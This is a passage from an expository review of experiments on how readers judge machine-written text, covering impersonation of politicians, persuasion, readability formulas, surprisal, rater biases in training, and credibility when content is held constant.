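Herbold and colleagues used "authentic" in yet another sense in their *Question Time* experiment, to mean that the named panellist had probably given the answer. They took 520 answers by 112 panellists and had GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, answer the same questions in the panellists' names. The model received the first paragraph of each panellist's Wikipedia page and instructions to write about 200 words in a conversational tone. In June 2024, 948 British adults judged the answers without knowing that a model had written any of them.

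One group saw a single answer at a time and rated its authenticity, its coherence (how logically it flowed) and its relevance to the question. Another group compared the real and machine answers side by side. An earlier version of the paper, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, gives the machine's advantage in standard deviations:

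| Rating | One answer at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Relevance | 1.23 | 0.84 |

The machine answers' lead in coherence was about twice their lead in authenticity when participants saw one answer at a time, and almost five times when they saw both. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because people in the side-by-side group made a single comparative rating instead of rating each answer. But in another group, who saw one answer with a short biography of the panellist, the machine answers' lead in authenticity was only 0.28. People seem to have been less impressed by the machine answers' authenticity when they had more information to judge it by.

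Participants did use what they knew about the speakers. When the researchers attached a real answer to a randomly chosen panellist, participants rated it 0.46 standard deviations less authentic. This knowledge gave them limited protection, however. They considered about half of the machine answers different in content from the real ones, but this difference had little relation to how authentic the machine answers seemed. In 13 of 50 differing pairs that the researchers examined, the machine answer took a different position from the panellist's.

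Some of the machine's advantage in relevance came from content. In 14 of those 50 pairs only the model addressed the question, while in two only the panellist did. The panellists also spoke live on television, and participants read transcripts of their answers. A fairer test of wording would give the panellists time to write and edit their answers.

The conclusion that style did not influence these judgements goes further than the evidence. The machine answers used a more varied vocabulary and more abstract nouns. This style evidently did not reveal that a model had written them, but it could have made them more convincing. Participants might have expected a public figure to speak in polished sentences and marked down the real transcripts for lacking them.

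### A better impression of the author, but no more persuasion

Policy messages written by a model have made their authors seem better informed than human-written messages did, but have not been more persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message.

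One experiment concerned a ban on smoking in public places and another a ban on assault weapons. In both, some participants read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, some read one by an ordinary person, and a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The human writers in the smoking experiment had a reason to try hard, because the researchers promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message.

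Compared with the control group, the model's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For the weapons ban, the gains were 1.8 points for the model and 2.4 for the humans. Neither difference between model and human was significant, and the confidence intervals rule out a model advantage of more than about two points for smoking and 0.7 points for weapons. In the remaining experiment, which tested only the model's messages on four other policies, including a carbon tax, the messages raised support by 3.2 points.

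Readers nevertheless judged the authors differently. Across the smoking and weapons experiments, people who read the model's messages rated the author 3.6 points better informed, 3.5 points more logical and 7.3 points less angry than people who read human messages did. In the weapons experiment, they also thought the author used less vivid storytelling. Readers formed these impressions from the text rather than from suspicion of a machine, since 94% of those who read the model's messages in the weapons experiment thought a human had written them.

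That impression did not depend on simpler prose. The researchers calculated each message's Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade needed to understand a text. The model's messages averaged 12.3 and the human ones 11.1, and the model used more long words. Technical vocabulary may have made the author seem knowledgeable even though it lowered measured readability. The model's messages were also about 18% longer, so they may have contained more evidence. The researchers did not ask how easy the messages felt to read, so either kind could have felt easier.

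Bai and colleagues investigated why the model's better impression did not make it more persuasive, using mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that the model gained 0.40 points of policy support relative to human writers by seeming to use more facts and evidence, and 0.38 by seeming more logical. It lost an estimated 0.60 points by seeming less unique and 0.72 by seeming less original. These figures can't simply be added up, because readers who find an author logical tend to find the same author well informed. But they suggest that the human messages seemed distinctive enough to make up for seeming less expert.

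Bai and colleagues warn that this analysis can't establish causes. Participants rated the authors after reading the messages, so they might have called an author logical because the message had persuaded them, rather than the other way around.

Support for a policy also depends only partly on factual beliefs. A gun owner might accept every factual claim in a message and still oppose a ban because he values the right to own the weapon. Equal persuasion therefore doesn't prove that people believed the model's claims and the human ones equally, but it does show that an author can seem better informed without winning more support for the policy. Bai and colleagues note that in earlier research, too, people could come to view a message more positively without changing their attitudes.

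### Inferring belief from ratings of style

Ratings of clarity may be a poor stand-in for belief, even though the two tend to go together. In the encyclopedia experiment, the correlation between clarity and trustworthiness was 0.60, but the machine articles were rated clearer (r = 0.26) with no significant difference in trustworthiness. If clarity produced trust to the extent that the correlation suggests, the gain in clarity should have raised trustworthiness by very roughly 0.60 × 0.26, or 0.16. The experiment detected a smaller difference in engagement, 0.13, so it would probably have detected this one too.

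One likely reason that ratings of clarity and trustworthiness correlate is that some people rate everything highly. If Anna gives every article 5 for both and Ben gives every article 3 for both, the two ratings will correlate perfectly, even if making an article clearer would change neither person's trust in it. The correlation therefore partly reflects how generous the raters are. To learn whether clear prose affects trust, researchers have to change the prose and see whether trust changes.

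Trust ratings have their own weakness, because a person's beliefs can change while her rating stays the same. The experiments on Moses and the Ark showed that people miss more errors when a question is easy to read. Someone who overlooks a false sentence in a smooth article comes away with a false belief, but has no reason to rate the article as more trustworthy than an accurate one. So the equal trust that people placed in Wikipedia's and ChatGPT's articles doesn't rule out that clear prose would have made them miss more errors, had the articles contained any.

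Asking readers about particular claims avoids both problems. Participants in the experiment with GPT-3's tweets did nearly this when they judged whether each tweet was accurate, although a tweet can contain several claims. With an article, researchers could put the same false statement in a clear version and a clumsy one, and later ask readers whether that statement is true. The comprehension questions in the encyclopedia experiment tested only whether people had understood what they read, but they could have served this purpose if the articles had contained errors.

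## Why machine-written text feels easy to read

Readers often call machine-written text easier to read than human text, but readability formulas often score it as harder, so perceived ease and formula scores evidently depend on different features of a text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who compared a human text with a model's chose the human one as more readable only about 30% of the time. Readers also found ChatGPT's encyclopedia articles clearer than Wikipedia's. But policy messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored as harder to read than human ones on the Flesch-Kincaid formula.

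### What the formula leaves out

The Flesch Reading Ease score, 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word), can be misleading, as two versions of one claim show:

- "If you drink coffee late at night then sleep it come hard."
- "Drinking coffee late at night can make it difficult to fall asleep."

Each version is a single sentence of 12 words, so each loses 1.015 × 12 = 12.18 points for sentence length. The clumsy version has 13 syllables, or 1.083 per word, so it loses another 91.65 points and scores 103.0. The polished version has 17 syllables, or 1.417 per word, so it loses another 119.85 points and scores 74.8. The clumsy version therefore scores 28 points easier, although "sleep it come hard" contains two grammatical errors and most readers would need a moment to work it out.

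The Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives easier text a higher score, ignores grammar and word order. Connectives, the words that show how two statements relate, also lower the score. "The bus was late because the road was icy" scores 94.3. Splitting it into "The road was icy. The bus was late." raises the score to 107.6, but the reader then has to guess that the ice caused the delay. Syllable counts are also a poor guide to whether people know a word, since "banana" has three syllables but is more familiar than "adze", which has one.

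*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) tests readability scores against the eye movements of adults reading English. Traditional formulas, commercial scoring systems and ratings by language models all predicted reading ease less well than the word properties that psychologists normally use to predict reading times. Readers generally spend less time on a word if it is short, common or predictable from the preceding words. Of these three properties, the Flesch formula covers only word length.

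### Predictable words

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. In bits, it is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Suppose that after "She spread butter on her", the word "toast" has a probability of 1/2 and the word "sleeve" has a probability of 1/1,024. The surprisal of "toast" is 1 bit, and the surprisal of "sleeve" is 10 bits. Each extra bit means the word was half as likely. Researchers usually take these probabilities from a language model. Readers tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal.

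A text can use long, uncommon words and still be predictable, because a rare word can have low surprisal in context. Few sentences contain "photosynthesis", for example, but the word is easy to predict after "Plants make sugar from sunlight in a process called".

Language models tend to produce predictable text because they choose words according to how probable they are. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every "token", which may be only part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Usually it picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities or with extra weight on the likelier words. People, by contrast, choose words to express what they have in mind, which may be a fact, a memory or a joke that a reader couldn't predict from the earlier text.

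In a simplified case where only three words could come next, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their surprisals would be 1, 2 and 2 bits. A model that always picked the most likely word would average 1 bit. A model that picked words in proportion to their probabilities would average 1.5 bits, and a person who used all three equally often would average 1.67.

Low surprisal does not guarantee good writing, since a text that repeats one phrase forever is extremely predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of how models write and how they judge writing, cites evidence that generated text is worse when it is very predictable or very unpredictable. It also notes that human writing is not usually the most probable text, so unpredictability is not in itself a fault.

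### Training on human ratings

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If raters like smooth prose, this process should make the model's prose smoother.

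Raters also have preferences about the form of an answer. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulated this kind of training, raters preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers containing lists 69% of the time. These preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that standard training can magnify small quirks in the ratings, and that reward models favour wordy answers and lists more than they should. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also warns that raters' biases can easily pass to the finished model.

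*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data and recommends fact-checking and expert raters as remedies. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that training models further, after they have learned to predict text, makes their writing even more predictable. It cites research that attributes this partly to typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text.

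How easy text feels to read may shape machine-written text during training, before ordinary readers see it. Raters may choose the answer that reads more easily, and the model then learns to write more answers like it. This is plausible, but predictable text doesn't always feel easy to read. Researchers could test the idea directly by having readers rate the reading ease of text the same model wrote before and after training on ratings.

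### Predicted reading times for rewritten news

The best evidence on the predictability of recent machine text comes from *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, published in October 2026. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) took 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors, and had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026, rewrite them. They instructed the model to use its own words and sentence structure but keep the facts and attributed statements, without adding or omitting anything of substance. It refused to rewrite four articles because of sensitive content, leaving 496 pairs of originals and rewrites. This design controls content much better than asking a model to write from a headline, although a rewrite can still drop a detail or change an emphasis.

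The rewritten articles differed from the originals in these ways, on average:

| Measure | Change in the machine version |
|---|---|
| Surprisal per word | −6.5% |
| Word length | +6.1% |
| How common the words are in English | −7.6% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +31.8% |
| Number of words | −2.7% |
| Predicted reading time per word | +1.6% |
| Predicted reading time for the whole article | −1.2% |

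In a text that averages 4 bits of surprisal per word, the 6.5% fall is 0.26 bits, which makes a typical word about 20% more probable. Cekini and colleagues calculated surprisal with OPT-125M, a much smaller model from a different company, so the fall is not just the result of GPT-5.6 Terra assigning high probability to its own wording.

The machine versions were more predictable, which should make reading easier, but had longer and rarer words, which should make it harder. The harder words slightly outweighed the predictability in the predicted reading times, which rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds per word. But because the machine versions were shorter, the predicted time for a whole article fell from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds.

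The reading times for these articles are predictions from a model, RoBERTa-RT, not measurements of people reading them. Cekini and colleagues trained the model on recordings of people's eye movements as they read newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedic texts, and it learned to predict how long their eyes rested on each word. On texts it had not seen, its estimate of the average time per word was off by 15 or 16 milliseconds, or about 8%. The difference it predicted between human and machine articles was only 3.5 milliseconds.

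A difference of 3.5 milliseconds can still be meaningful when the model's error is 15 milliseconds, because if the errors vary at random from one article to the next, they will mostly cancel out over 496 pairs. But adding articles would not remove an error that always runs in the same direction. For example, if RoBERTa-RT gives slightly too much weight to word length, it would overestimate the reading time of nearly every machine version, because nearly all of them have longer words. Testing the model on human-written text can't rule out such an error, and Cekini and colleagues call for studies with real readers.

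Measured reading times show the opposite. People read ChatGPT's encyclopedia articles and GPT-3's tweets faster than human ones, though in both experiments the model also chose its own content. The human texts also differed, because Wikipedia openings are dense with names, dates and definitions, while news reporters write for people in a hurry. The measured times are therefore better evidence about readers, but the predicted times come from a better comparison of wording. Researchers could combine these strengths by recording people's eye movements as they read the 496 pairs.

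### Harder words, happier readers

Of the studies that asked readers, one on scientific writing comes closest to measuring felt ease directly. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) took 3,000 passages from language technology papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them. They had GPT-3.5 improve each passage, using prompts based on those their colleagues and students used, such as "Please polish the following text". The polished passages had longer words, words people learn later in life, and more adverbial clauses (such as those beginning with "although" or "when").

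A passage can score as harder on a readability formula and still become smoother to read. In one of the examples, the human author wrote that "recently, a lot of attention is paid to" translation between many languages. In GPT-3.5's version, the subject "has garnered considerable interest". The new wording is longer and more formal, but it also corrects the tense.

Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of passages, with two people judging each pair. They chose which passage better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently", which closely matches the idea of felt ease. They favoured the polished versions by 0.38 standard deviations on clarity, a measure that combined this statement with one about understanding. The preference on trustworthiness was only 0.10 standard deviations and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Readers of the encyclopedia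 articles also noticed a gain in clarity without clearly trusting the text more.

This was a pilot study, and its design made it more likely to find a difference. Miletić and Falk chose the pairs whose versions differed most, and some of their prompts asked specifically for better readability or coherence. The 400 judgements also came from only 20 people, some of whom clearly trusted the human versions more, while others strongly preferred the polished ones. The five participants interviewed afterwards generally disliked AI writing, and most of them had tried to guess which passage involved AI. If that dislike affected their ratings, the true gain in how easy the text felt to read may have been larger.

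Articles that debunk false claims about COVID-19 show a similar split between formula and reader. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, collected 1,498 such articles by professional fact-checkers and had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral write their own articles about the same claims. They scored both kinds with the Automated Readability Index, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the number of characters per word and words per sentence. The machine articles came out about two to three grades harder. (Flesch-Kincaid grades agree for Llama-2 and Mistral. The published figure for GPT-4 has a minus sign, which contradicts the paper's own description and looks like a misprint.)

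Readers nevertheless found the machine articles clearer. Ninety-nine Americans each compared five pairs of articles without knowing that AI had written any of them. In 62% of the 495 comparisons, they said the machine article used clearer and more understandable language. Length can't explain this, because Zhou and colleagues used only pairs of similar length.

Participants liked that the machine articles began with the main point, stayed on the subject and kept a calm tone, qualities the formulas seem to have missed. They described some human articles as scattered, or as angry and accusatory. They also praised the "everyday terms" in the machine articles, even though those articles scored worse for readability. Some of these advantages come from content, since an article that leaves out a digression makes fewer claims. The 62% therefore probably overstates how much clearer the machine articles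 would have seemed if only the wording had differed.

The formulas had some relation to these readers' judgments. A machine article was more likely to be rated clearer if its Flesch-Kincaid grade was low relative to the human article's, with each extra unit multiplying the odds of a better clarity rating by 0.66. But the Automated Readability Index, included in the same analysis, had the opposite relation, with each extra unit multiplying the odds by 1.41. For an article one unit harder on both, the odds change by a factor of about 0.93, which is hardly any change.

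Machine-written donation appeals scored as much harder to read than human ones in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026). The study compared short social media posts for cancer research charities written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the Flesch scale, where lower scores mean harder text, GPT-4.5's posts scored 1.60 standard deviations below those by people trained in behavioural science and 1.56 below those by ordinary Americans competing for a bonus. If the scores follow bell curves of similar width, the average GPT-4.5 post was harder than about 94% of the human ones.

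The posts were only about 36 words long, so a few words could change a score a lot. Replacing a one-syllable word with a four-syllable one lowers the score of a 36-word post by 3 × 84.6 / 36, or about 7 points. But GPT-4.5 consistently used longer words, and its average word length was more than two standard deviations above that of either group of people.

On a seven-point scale, readers rated the machine posts more persuasive than those by trained writers (5.09 against 4.84) and ordinary Americans (4.81 against 4.46). They also gave the machine posts a slightly larger share of a ten-cent bonus. Caffier and colleagues suggest that polished prose with fewer typing errors may have helped GPT-4.5, but they did not test this. Its posts also used more positive and more moral language, which could make an appeal persuasive even if it were no easier to read. Because participants did not rate ease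 of reading, the experiments show only that text can score as much harder to read and still persuade more.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Machine text sometimes scores as easier to read than human text. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, compared human and machine texts in English and Arabic, but scored readability only in English because the formulas do not work reliably for Arabic. Six models wrote English tweets that conveyed an emotion, such as joy or sarcasm, without naming it. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the human posts scored 72.1, while the models' averages ranged from 78.6 for Jais, a model designed for Arabic, to 92.2 for DeepSeek.

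| Texts | Human writers | Model's task | Machine text by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation appeals (Caffier and colleagues) | Students trained in behavioural science; paid members of the public | Persuade people to donate | Harder |
| COVID-19 explanations (Zhou and colleagues) | Professional fact-checkers | Write a detailed article that weighs sources and evidence | Harder |
| Tweets about emotions (Alsadhan) | Social media users | Convey an emotion through an everyday topic | Easier |

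Genre probably explains part of the disagreement, since fact-checks use terms such as "clinical trial" and a model that imitates them will too. But the donation appeals and the emotional tweets were both short social media posts, and they had opposite results. The instructions may matter more here. A model asked to persuade strangers to fund cancer research is likely to use formal words such as "research" and "support", while a model asked for a tweet about a bad morning can use everyday words such as "coffee".

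News articles provide clearer evidence that instructions affect readability. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) had a model make very small changes to some existing articles and write new articles based on others. The lightly edited articles consistently scored as easier to read. Whether a study finds "AI text" hard or easy to read may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

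Choosing different human writers could also reverse a result. People often leave full stops out of social media posts. If someone writes three six-word sentences without full stops, a program that relies on punctuation will count one 18-word sentence, and the Flesch score will drop by about 12 points. The gap between the human posts and GPT-4o's was 15.5 points, so missing punctuation could explain much of it. Human posts also scored as harder on the Dale-Chall formula, which counts words that aren't on a list of familiar ones. Slang and misspellings would count as unfamiliar even if readers understood them easily.

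Professional writers make fewer such errors, so a model has less to correct. The donation study is a partial counterexample, since GPT-4.5's posts were harder to read than the human ones by almost the same margin whether or not the human writers had academic training. But everyone in that study was writing carefully for a researcher, so neither group resembled people posting for their friends.

Even studies of similar rewriting tasks disagree about whether machine text has a more varied vocabulary. Vocabulary became more varied when GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote news, but generally less varied when GPT-3.5 polished scientific papers. The studies used different models, prompts and measures of variety, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Greater predictability may be a more consistent feature of machine text because it follows from how models choose words, but this needs testing across more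 genres.

Predictable wording, correct grammar and clear organisation could together explain why machine text feels easy to read despite its longer words. Adults who read the news know the word "difficult", so it may barely slow them down, whereas a grammatical error can make them restart the sentence. There is no evidence yet linking surprisal to felt ease in the same texts. If predictability matters, the rewritten articles whose surprisal fell most should feel easiest compared with their originals, even when their words are longer.

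## Credibility when the content is held constant

Readers often find machine-written text easier to read and sometimes believe it more, but in most experiments so far the model produced the content as well as the wording. To test whether smooth wording makes a text more believable, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the content the same. Several recent experiments come close, but none keeps the content completely constant.

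### Content, wording and their interaction

Suppose readers give a human-written text an average of 50 out of 100 for believability and a machine-written text on the same topic 60. Comparing these two texts reveals a gap of 10 points but not its cause. We would also need ratings of two hybrids, one that puts the human's content into the machine's wording and one that puts the machine's content into the human's wording. With invented ratings for the hybrids, the four averages might be:

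| | Human wording | Machine wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human content | 50 | 53 |
| Machine content | 54 | 60 |

Let B(content, wording) be the average rating of a text, with H for human and M for machine. The gap then has three parts:

content effect = B(M, H) − B(H, H) = 54 − 50 = 4

wording effect = B(H, M) − B(H, H) = 53 − 50 = 3

interaction = B(M, M) − B(M, H) − B(H, M) + B(H, H) = 60 − 54 − 53 + 50 = 3

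The interaction is the extra effect of changing content and wording together. It would be positive if clear wording helped readers follow a strong argument they would otherwise have missed, and negative if it exposed weaknesses in an argument that muddled prose had hidden.

If wording and content interact, the effect of wording depends on the content. In this example, the machine's wording adds 3 points to the human's content (50 to 53) but 6 points to the machine's content (54 to 60). An experiment on human drafts might therefore not show how much wording matters when a model writes from scratch.

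Researchers can estimate the wording effect by having a model reword a human text, which produces the hybrid in the top right of the table. They can also match human and machine texts by choosing or editing them to make the same arguments. If the match is good, any remaining difference in belief comes from wording.

Mediation analysis leaves the texts unchanged and estimates how much of the credibility gap is explained by readers' ratings of how easy the texts are to read. Even when it works perfectly, it doesn't separate wording from content. A familiar argument can feel easy to read even when it is badly worded, and a spelling mistake can make an author seem careless without slowing the reader down.

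### Simpler summaries of the same research

Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, took an early step towards controlling content by comparing human and machine summaries of the same scientific papers. The journal *PNAS* asks authors for a technical abstract and a "significance statement" for readers outside their field. Markowitz gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 800 papers, with instructions based on the journal's, and compared the significance statements it wrote with the authors' own. GPT-4 used more common words, and its statements scored as slightly easier to read on the Flesch scale (17.6 against 12.9), though both scores indicate very difficult text.

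Markowitz then showed 274 Americans statements from five of the papers, choosing those whose original and GPT-4 versions differed most in how common their words were. On seven-point scales, readers rated GPT-4's versions 1.47 points clearer. They also rated the scientists behind them more credible (4.72 against 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15). Readers were more inclined to attribute GPT-4's versions to a human than they were the originals, so suspicion of AI did not put GPT-4's versions at a disadvantage.

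When Markowitz repeated the experiment with 250 new people and 20 papers, the gain in clarity shrank by about a quarter, to 1.09 points. The gain in trustworthiness shrank by three quarters, from 0.28 to 0.07, and was no longer significant. The gain in credibility, 0.08, was not significant either. Markowitz suggests that the pairs in the larger set may have differed less in wording, or that the effect may depend on the subject. Smaller differences in wording probably don't explain the whole drop, because readers still noticed a large gain in clarity. The original experiment used only five papers, so one or two unusual pairs could have produced much of its gain in trust.

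Clearer summaries may also have helped people understand the research. People who read GPT-4's summaries described the findings more accurately in their own words, although they did not do significantly better on a multiple-choice question. GPT-4 and GPT-4o marked the written answers, and they might have given higher marks to answers that echoed GPT-4's phrasing.

These summaries control content only loosely. GPT-4 worked from the abstract, not from the authors' significance statement, and was told to avoid numbers unless they were necessary. The two versions described the same research but may not have reported the same facts.

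### Matching the arguments

Four experiments in *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* come closer to isolating wording. They compared persuasive messages by GPT-4o with messages by ordinary people. In Experiments 1 and 2, the human messages scored better on measures of readability, yet readers found GPT-4o's messages easier to read, thought them more truthful and liked them more. Readers' judgments followed the same pattern in Experiment 3, where the researchers matched the messages for measured readability, and in Experiment 4, where they matched the arguments as well.

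The researchers matched the arguments because GPT-4o might produce more typical ones than people do. Its reasons to cycle to work might include exercise, cost and clean air, while a person might describe the neighbours she meets on the way. Readers have probably heard the typical reasons many times, and repetition makes statements seem truer. GPT-4o's messages could therefore have felt easy to read and seemed true because of their content. Experiment 4 makes that explanation much less likely.

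Matching the messages on measured readability is less informative. The human messages scored as easier to read before matching, so measured readability could not have explained GPT-4o's advantage. Experiment 3 does confirm that how easy a text feels to read depends on features the readability formula misses.

Together, the experiments are the most direct evidence that machine wording can make a message seem truer. But matching the arguments could shrink the advantage without eliminating it. If GPT-4o led by 10 points when it chose its own arguments and by 4 points when the arguments matched, it would lead in both experiments even though content explained most of the original lead. Estimating the share due to wording would require comparing the size of the lead with and without matching, on the same topics and with similar readers.

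Messages that make the same argument can also differ in content. A researcher could reasonably count "School uniforms save parents money" and "School uniforms save parents money because children stop competing over brands" as the same argument, but only the second gives a reason. Even messages that are well matched on arguments can differ in many such details, and if a model writes fuller explanations, its text would gain credibility from them.

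Other differences, such as typing errors, the order of the points or the use of hedges, are clearly differences in wording, but they may affect belief without affecting how easy the text feels to read, as a spelling mistake can. Experiment 4 could therefore show a real wording effect that has little to do with ease of reading.

The paper suggests that people constantly predict what comes next as they read, much as language models do when they write. A model's text would then tend to match readers' expectations. This fits the finding that surprisal fell when a model rewrote news articles. Researchers could test the idea by measuring the surprisal of each matched message. If the idea is right, the most predictable messages should feel easiest to read and seem truest, whether a person or a model wrote them.

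### One opinion in two versions

Researchers can start with one person's opinion and have a model express it, instead of matching messages by different authors. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,501 British adults in June and July 2025, in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. For each of three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory in the UK, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

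Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it in only 23% of cases, usually very little, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main analysis left out cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would be unlikely to publish the AI version. On scales from 0 to 100, readers found the AI versions 9.5 points clearer, 8.7 points more relevant and 23.4 points more informative. They also thought the writers were better educated, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. The ratings cover several qualities that readers may use to judge a message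 or its author, but they do not measure belief directly.

Informativeness rose more than twice as much as clarity, which suggests that the models added content as well as improving the wording. This could have happened even though the writers approved the text, since someone who opposes a tax because it is expensive might approve a paragraph that also calls it hard to enforce. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, judged against how the writers described themselves.

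The best clue to the role of wording comes from comparing what the models had to work with. This table gives the average size of the shift across 20 of the ratings, whether each rating rose or fell:

| What the model received | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

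When models received the writer's full paragraph, the shift was still 46% to 57% as large as when they received only a rating and had to generate all the reasons. If the models kept the writer's content when they had it, wording would account for about half of the shift seen with only a rating.

That condition probably didn't hold, in which case wording explains less than half. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which models changed the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar. Asking a model to "improve" a paragraph leaves even more room for additions, which may be why it produced a larger shift than "rewrite".

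Other rewriting studies have found changes in content too. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to reply to posts that cast doubt on vaccines. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI tool that helped them compose a reply or reworked their draft. AI help made the replies more informative and more analytical. On a seven-point scale of effectiveness, people whose drafts the tool had reworked rated their own replies higher (6.16) than people who wrote alone did (5.69), but these ratings came from the writers, not from readers.

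Rewriting can also remove content. Miletić and Falk found that GPT-3.5 often deleted references to other work when it polished passages from scientific papers. A reader who values references might therefore trust the polished version less, which would hide some of the benefit of better wording.

Wording could explain more than half of the shift in the political paragraphs. Giving the models bullet points with the writers' main reasons reduced the shift only from 10.5 to 10.2 points. The large drop came when the models received full paragraphs, which contained the writers' own phrasing as well as extra detail. The models may have kept some of that phrasing, leaving the rewritten paragraphs only partly in the machine's style. If so, the shift of 4.8 to 6.0 points would understate the effect of changing the wording completely.

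The average also includes ratings that have little to do with credibility, such as how hopeful or angry the writer seemed. If giving the model a full paragraph removed most of the gain in informativeness but none of the gain in optimism, the average could still fall by half, while the remaining effect on credibility might be much smaller. The results therefore suggest that wording alone changes how readers see a text and its author, but they do not show that it accounts for half of any gain in credibility.

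### Rewritten abstracts and trust

Studies that asked scientific readers directly about trust have found little effect of machine rewriting. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with machine-learning expertise judged abstracts of papers that predate ChatGPT's release. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small Meta model), and a version the model wrote from the rest of the paper. Some readers knew how each abstract was written, and the others had to guess.

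Readers who had to guess gave the edited abstracts an average of 0.82 for clarity and the originals 0.63, on a scale from −2 to 2. For trust, they gave the edited abstracts an average of 0.28 and the originals 0.38. With only about 33 judgements of each version, neither gap is good evidence of a real difference. When these readers saw all three versions together, they had no significant preference.

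Readers who knew the source, by contrast, chose the edited abstract 55% of the time, and they account for the study's overall preference for edited abstracts. They may have liked the idea of a human author with an AI editor, so their choices are weak evidence about the effect of wording.

The polished passages from scientific papers likewise seemed clearer but hardly more trustworthy. Miletić and Falk defined trustworthiness partly as presenting arguments clearly, so better wording should have raised it somewhat even if readers believed the claims no more.

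These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments with GPT-4o's persuasive messages. Published scientists have usually revised their abstracts several times, so a model has less to fix in them than in an ordinary person's message. Experts can also judge a paper by its methods and results. A lay reader deciding whether a short message is true has less evidence to use, so the wording may matter more to her.

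### Trust with real money, and changes of opinion

Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game to test whether they would act on their impressions. For each of four paragraphs, the reader received 20p and decided how much to give the author. The experimenters said they would triple whatever the reader gave and the author could then return some of it, so a reader who trusted the author had reason to give more. In a separate study, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a political proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it.

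Readers handed over 1.56p more when AI had written the paragraph than when the writer had written it alone. AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both advantages were much larger for pairs of paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed readers' impressions in the original study:

| How much AI had changed impressions | Extra trust (out of 20p) | Extra persuasion (out of 100 points) |
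|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.58p | No significant difference |
| A lot | 2.49p | 2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues infer that the gains in trust and persuasion came specifically from AI changing how readers saw the writers. An alternative explanation is that AI changes impressions most when the human paragraph is weak. The AI version would then beat a weak paragraph easily, without being any more persuasive than other AI paragraphs. Invented persuasion scores show why the size of the advantage can't separate these explanations:

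| Explanation | Little change: human | Little change: AI | A lot of change: human | A lot of change: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak human paragraphs | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Unusually persuasive AI paragraphs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Under either explanation, the AI paragraphs have no advantage where the AI changed little and a 3-point advantage where it changed a lot. Comparing the human paragraphs between the two groups, and then the AI paragraphs, would distinguish the explanations.

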